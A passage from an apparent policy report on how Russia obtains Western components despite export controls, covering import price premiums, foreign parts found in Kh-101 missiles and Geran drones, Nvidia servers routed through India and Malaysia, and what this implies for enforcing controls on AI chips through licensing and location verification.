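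Export values can overstate supply when prices rise. The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose 76% from 2021 to 2024, but the quantity fell 13%, so the average unit price roughly doubled (1.76 / 0.87 = 2.02). Some of the price increase may reflect better bearings, since Russian factories that used to buy precision parts in Europe may now order higher grades from China.

Risinger and Hilgenstock measure Russia's price premium, which is how much more it pays than other buyers for the same type of good. Russia already paid China a premium for CHP goods in 2021. That premium doubled in 2023, when Chinese sales rose sharply, and reached about 300% in 2025, so Russia paid about four times as much as China's other customers. Across all its suppliers, however, Russia's premium over the world price was below 50% for most of the war.

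Both figures can be right, because they use different benchmarks. Suppose that a Russian factory used to buy a German bearing for $10 and now pays $8 for a Chinese one:

| Benchmark | Price | How the Russian price of $8 compares |
|---|---|---|
| What China's other customers pay | $2 | Premium of 300% |
| World average, including expensive German bearings | $6 | Premium of 33% |
| What the factory paid before the war | $10 | 20% cheaper |

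Russia's other suppliers also lower the overall premium. In the two tiers with the most trade, they sold to Russia at a discount (Tier 2) or for only slightly more than the world price (Tier 3.A). The results depend heavily on method. Risinger and Hilgenstock weight goods by quantity, so cheap parts sold in bulk count for more than a few costly machines. They make no claim about what caused the premiums and have yet to investigate why the overall premium seems to have declined recently.

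As in the last row of the example, a Russian factory can pay less than it used to and still be overcharged if the product is of lower quality. This may explain a result that seems to contradict the evidence above. Egorov and colleagues found that the price per kilogram of sanctioned goods rose no faster than that of other goods, which they say could mean that Russia was buying lower-quality or cheaper varieties. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russia's new suppliers were cheaper than its old ones, although its import prices as a whole jumped 15.7% in the second quarter of 2022. Simola cites Russian survey data showing that substitutes, particularly Chinese ones, were often of lower quality.

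The evidence that Russia has been overcharged for machine tools is strong. The premium on Chinese machine tools was modest before the invasion and settled near 300% in 2025, because Russia has almost nowhere else to buy them. Premiums on Chinese goods are smallest in Tiers 1 and 2, which include chips, but those figures exclude the main chip route, through Hong Kong, which trade statistics count separately from mainland China. The best evidence on chip prices is still the customs records, which show them nearly doubling, though it is hard to tell how much of that increase reflects changes in the kinds of chips Russia ordered.

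### What the wreckage shows

On 13 June 2023 a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile hit an apartment building in Kryvyi Rih, in central Ukraine, and killed 11 people, including a child. It carried 53 critical components imported from democratic countries, a measure of how much it depends on foreign parts. But Russia could have bought some of them before the invasion, when many were legal to sell.

Dates on the parts can show whether a weapon was built entirely from old stock. The Geran-4 drone shot down in August 2026 was not, because it contained American timing chips made that March. Ukrainian military intelligence publishes lists of the parts it finds in Russian weapons. Its list for the Geran-4 includes amplifiers, a voltage converter and a signal processor from Texas Instruments, transistors from Germany's Infineon and capacitors from Japan's Nichicon, according to Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence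 of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone*.

Other Geran drones have also contained recently made parts. Ukraine's military recovered a Geran-5, another new jet-powered drone, in January 2026. The Kyiv Independent reported that it contained two CTS timing chips, one made in February 2024 and the other in September 2025. Investigators had not dated any other chips in the drone. The older and much more common Geran-2 contained parts made in 2024 and 2025.

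These finds prove that chips made after the bans reach Russian weapons factories, sometimes within a few months. They don't show how many chips arrive, what Russia paid for them or how many more drones it would have built without the controls. A chip shortage could reduce the number of drones Russia builds without being visible in the wreckage, since every drone Ukraine shoots down could still contain the chip.

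### Effects on weapons production

Russia greatly increased its arms production despite the controls. Feldstein and Brauer report that its defence spending was an estimated 7.5% of GDP in early 2024, and quote a Russian weapons manufacturer who said he had "no problems" getting chips. Russia has also moved production of the Geran, originally an Iranian drone, to a factory in its Tatarstan region. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, the factory at first assembled parts sent from Iran.

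It is harder to say whether Russia would have produced even more without the controls. Egorov and colleagues come closest to an answer, though they measured company revenue rather than weapons. They compared Russian firms that had imported soon-to-be-banned goods before the war with similar firms that had not. The first group's revenue fell about 14% relative to the second, and about 20% in science and technology. Firms with military contracts were hit about as hard as the rest. The affected firms also won 31% less in government contracts by value, so the state does not seem to have compensated them with extra orders. Competitors may have taken over some of that work, in which case the country's total output fell by less.

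The same study found no significant drop in imports of the parts that Ukrainian intelligence had identified as critical to Russian weapons. The value of these imports rose relative to other goods, while their weight rose less, which suggests higher prices. Egorov and colleagues conclude that the Russian state probably gave these parts priority and obtained them by evading the controls, while the broader military supply chain faced shortages.

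Shortages can also lower the quality of weapons without reducing their number. Feldstein and Brauer report that Russian manufacturers use ordinary commercial chips in place of heat-resistant military-grade ones, and add heat sinks and thick insulation to keep the substitutes cool. The generator of the Orlan-10, a reconnaissance drone, uses a Texas Instruments chip common in heating and air-conditioning systems. Feldstein and Brauer give no failure rates for the substitutes, and an ordinary chip may be good enough for an attack drone that flies only once.

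Miller thinks the controls are "probably already causing bottlenecks" in Russian arms production, but notes that the industry's secrecy makes this hard to confirm. He also found little evidence that Russia's own chip factories have increased production, probably because the controls limit their access to Western tools and materials.

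## What does the Russian case show about enforcing controls on AI chips?

The United States restricts exports of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, to Russia and China. Resellers evade the controls on both countries in similar ways, often through Hong Kong. But AI chips are much bigger and more expensive than the small parts in a missile, and China can spend far more on them than Russia can, so only some of the lessons from Russia apply to AI chips.

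### Nvidia hardware in Russia

At least $108 million worth of products from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has reached Russia since February 2022. The Finnish public broadcaster Yle calculated this from customs records, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). More than 300 companies sold the goods, and most appear in the records only once. Nearly 80 of the sellers are on US or EU sanctions lists. Sanctioning the rest might achieve little, since a company that sold to Russia only once may have no further business there to lose.

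China appears often in the records, but some of the goods passed through the EU. Luminor, a company based near Helsinki, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg firm under EU sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. Luminor's chief executive faces charges of violating sanctions and denies them, according to nra.lv's *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā* (2026). The documents list another Finnish company, Finnlife, as the logistics agent for Nvidia computer equipment that Mayak received from Turkey. Finnlife's owner says the company broke no sanctions.

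The total is a poor measure of Russia's AI capacity, because Nvidia's products vary so much. Ukrainian investigators have found its Jetson Orin modules in Russian weapons. The modules are small computers, many costing a few hundred dollars, that let a robot or drone process camera images on board. One dated March 2025 was in an S-71M cruise missile, and others were in a V2U drone and the MS001, a variant of the Shahed drone. Nvidia told TechSpot in 2025 that it sells the modules to students, developers and startups, and would cut off any distributor that broke US export controls.

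A Jetson module can help a drone recognise a target, but it is far too weak to train a large AI model. Nvidia's gaming cards are more powerful, and servers with its data-centre chips are more powerful still. Press accounts of Yle's findings do not give the share of the $108 million that each of these products made up.

A much larger delivery of AI servers went through India. *How a Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024), a Bloomberg investigation, found that the drug company Shreya sent 1,111 Dell servers to two Russian trading companies between April and August 2024. Specifications for 998 of them listed Nvidia's H100 chip. Each server of this model holds eight, so the 998 contained nearly 8,000. The shipments were worth $300 million, or about $270,000 per server, and were legal in India. Shreya did not respond to Bloomberg's questions,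 and Dell said it had stopped selling in Russia in February 2022.

At least 834 of the servers had papers listing Malaysia as their country of origin. India imported 1,407 servers of the same model from Malaysia between March and August 2024, so most of those imports may have gone on to Russia.

These servers alone were worth nearly three times Yle's total for almost five years. Neither investigation explains the difference. Two likely reasons are that a customs declaration for a Dell server may name Dell and not Nvidia, and that the Russian records researchers use are incomplete after 2023. Yle's figure is therefore best read as a minimum. Other products show similar gaps. Russian customs figures showed imports of Intel processors falling 95% in 2024, while the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought about 30% more processors than the year before, according to TechSpot.

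The servers probably also account for much of the surge in Indian exports of high-priority electronics to Russia in mid-2024, which collapsed after the American warning to Indian banks. The surge was in the tier that includes computer processing units, and $300 million of servers over five months averages $60 million a month. If the servers were much of the surge, it may have collapsed because one large exporter stopped, rather than because many traders lost access to their banks, though the warning could still have made that exporter stop.

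More recently, Chinese resellers have advertised AI servers to Russian buyers on the messaging app Telegram. One of them, Runli Tech, offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in October 2026, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. At eight chips per server, that would be 640 chips. Runli said the servers were in Malaysia and that it planned to send them to Hong Kong and then to Russia or elsewhere. The advertisement does not prove that Runli had or delivered the servers, but trade data show it has shipped some semiconductors and servers to Russia in the past three years. Runli declined to comment.

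Russia may also depend on the networks that smuggle chips into China. RBC-Ukraine reported that the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus found H100 and H200 chips had reached Russia through China and a network of shell companies. When the scandal over this trade broke, Chinese intermediaries ran short of stock and urgently tried to order from an American company, which refused for fear of prosecution.

### How AI chips differ from missile parts

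The Kh-101 missile that hit Kryvyi Rih contained 53 critical foreign components, so 1,000 such missiles would need 53,000. The table compares that with a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. Several AI companies have built clusters at least that large. The table assumes an average price of $10 per missile part and uses the server price from the Indian case.

| | Parts for 1,000 missiles | Cluster of 100,000 H100 chips |
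|---|---|---|
| What has to arrive | 53,000 small components | 12,500 servers |
| Cost | About $530,000 | About $3.4 billion |
| Extra cost if authorities seize half of all shipments | About $530,000 | About $3.4 billion |

Controls that stop half the goods would hardly affect a missile factory, which could easily afford to order twice as many parts as it needs. But they could seriously set back an AI company. The buyer of the cluster would have to find another $3.4 billion and another 12,500 servers, or make do with half the computing power.

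However, blocking a single part that Russia cannot replace could halt missile production, because a missile is useless without its guidance processor. Controls on weapons parts have to stop almost all shipments, but perhaps of only a few parts. Controls on AI chips do some good even when many chips get through, because a cluster with half its chips still works, but more slowly.

AI chips also seem easier to monitor. Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, whereas many companies make microcontrollers. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms and draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a large cluster needs a data centre with a substantial power supply. Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the machines, which they can't do for microcontrollers scattered among Russian arms factories.

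But smugglers can also earn much more from each shipment of AI chips. A reseller who adds 20% to the price of a $270,000 server makes $54,000. To earn as much from $2 controllers, even at double the normal price, the reseller would have to sell 27,000 of them. As in Funke and Wende's model of trade with Russia, resellers keep going as long as the markup exceeds the cost of evasion, and the markup on an AI server can cover a lot of false paperwork.

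### Smuggling to China

The best available estimate suggests that the size and price of AI servers have not prevented large-scale smuggling. The research group Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, though the true amount could be much lower or higher. The median estimate is more than 80 times the number of H100s confirmed in the Indian shipments to Russia.

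The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate make up about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of around 2 million H100 equivalents. Without them China would have had about 1.3 million, so smuggling raised its computing power by roughly half. That is a serious failure of enforcement, but the controls may still have had a large effect, because Chinese companies would probably have bought far more chips if they could have ordered them freely from Nvidia.

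Nvidia long disputed that such smuggling took place. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has now admitted it after years of denials, TechSpot reported.

American export policy is also less strict for China than for Russia, which faces a near-total ban. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for certain chips to China. One of its conditions limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States. Lawful sales may reduce demand for smuggled chips of the same type, but they also make smuggling harder to spot, because a recently made Nvidia server in Shanghai may have a licence, while one in Moscow is almost certainly there in breach of American rules.

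Chinese companies can also use AI chips without importing them, for example by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. The chips stay where the exporter said they would be. Russian missile makers cannot rent processors this way, because the processor has to be in the missile.

### Money and data for enforcement

In 2022 the American think tank CSIS, prompted partly by the Western parts in Russian weapons, concluded that BIS lacked the data tools to trace smuggling networks. The Indian case supports this criticism. Lin and colleagues explain that Bloomberg's reporters found the servers in records from two commercial trade-tracking firms. An agency with good analysts and the same data could in principle have noticed them after the first shipments.

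In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS, another Washington think tank, made a similar case about AI chips. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024. They recommended more money for BIS, which at the time had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. They also recommended technology to check where chips are, and rewards for whistleblowers. Rewards could be particularly useful against chains of intermediaries, because employees of a trading company may know the real customer when the manufacturer does not.

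Congress has partly followed the advice on funding by raising BIS's annual budget from $191 million to $235 million for fiscal year 2026. That is less than the value of the servers one Indian company sent to Russia in five months. In 2025, members of Congress introduced bills on the other two recommendations.

Investigations of single companies remain slow. In 2024, Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), there were no public charges as of 1 December 2026. In two years, a shell company of the kind that supplies Russia could be closed and replaced several times.

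### Licences for whole countries

In November 2026 the United States took a broader approach to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, or to resell them within those countries. Companies with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. BIS filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

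The rule also limits remote access. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. They must check who owns or controls their customers. BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

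The main approach against Russia has been to list individual firms, but traders can escape a listing by registering a new company. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to make that harder with a rule that extended its listings to certain affiliates of listed firms, but then suspended the rule for a year. The suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

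A licence requirement for a whole country applies to a new company from its first order, and officials can examine the buyer before the chips leave. But honest buyers have to apply too, and without enough staff to review the applications, BIS will either delay lawful trade or approve sales without checking them properly. Country-wide licensing is more practical for AI chips than for ordinary ones because AI chips have far fewer buyers. Requiring a licence for every microcontroller going to Malaysia, a major centre for packaging chips and assembling electronics, would disrupt industries all over the world.

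The EU's closest equivalent to the American rule is its narrow ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan. The American rule covers much larger economies and some of Nvidia's most valuable products, but it requires a licence instead of banning exports.

Runli's reaction suggests that resellers expect some difficulty. According to WireScreen, the company warned Russian buyers on the day the rule took effect that having chips in stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed a legal re-export. American law already prohibited such re-exports to Russia, so the main change is in how hard it is to get the chips into Malaysia.

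However, the rule might not have stopped the Indian shipments. If Dell assembled the servers in its own Malaysian plant, the exemption for American companies could have covered the chips. Sending the servers on to India would not have required a licence under the rule either, because India is not one of the five countries. Resellers may also move to countries outside the list. BIS can add countries to it, and the Commerce Department says it will consider import restrictions and tighter export rules for governments that tolerate evasion. These measures resemble the American threat to foreign banks over Russia, but they would target whole countries.

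### Checking where a chip is

A government could also require AI chips to prove their location. In the simplest method, a computer at a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

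Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a signal from a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in Hong Kong.

A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network can delay the reply even from a nearby chip. The method is also too coarse to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. It fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from somewhere else. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, but an exporter required to report missing chips would then know which customer to question. For the Indian servers, a few missing replies, or replies from too far away, in spring 2024 might have alerted Dell and Nvidia before most of the shipments left.

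Location checks would not help with most of the parts in Russian weapons. A microcontroller costing a dollar or two has no internet connection of its own, and adding the necessary security could cost more than the chip. Location checks also would not detect remote access. If a Chinese company rented a chip in Malaysia, the check would correctly show that the chip was in Malaysia.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed location software that customers can choose to install. A voluntary system mainly helps honest buyers show that they still have their chips, because a smuggler can decline to use it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification for advanced chips before export and requiring exporters to tell BIS about suspected diversion. The bill will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress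 ends on 3 January 2027.
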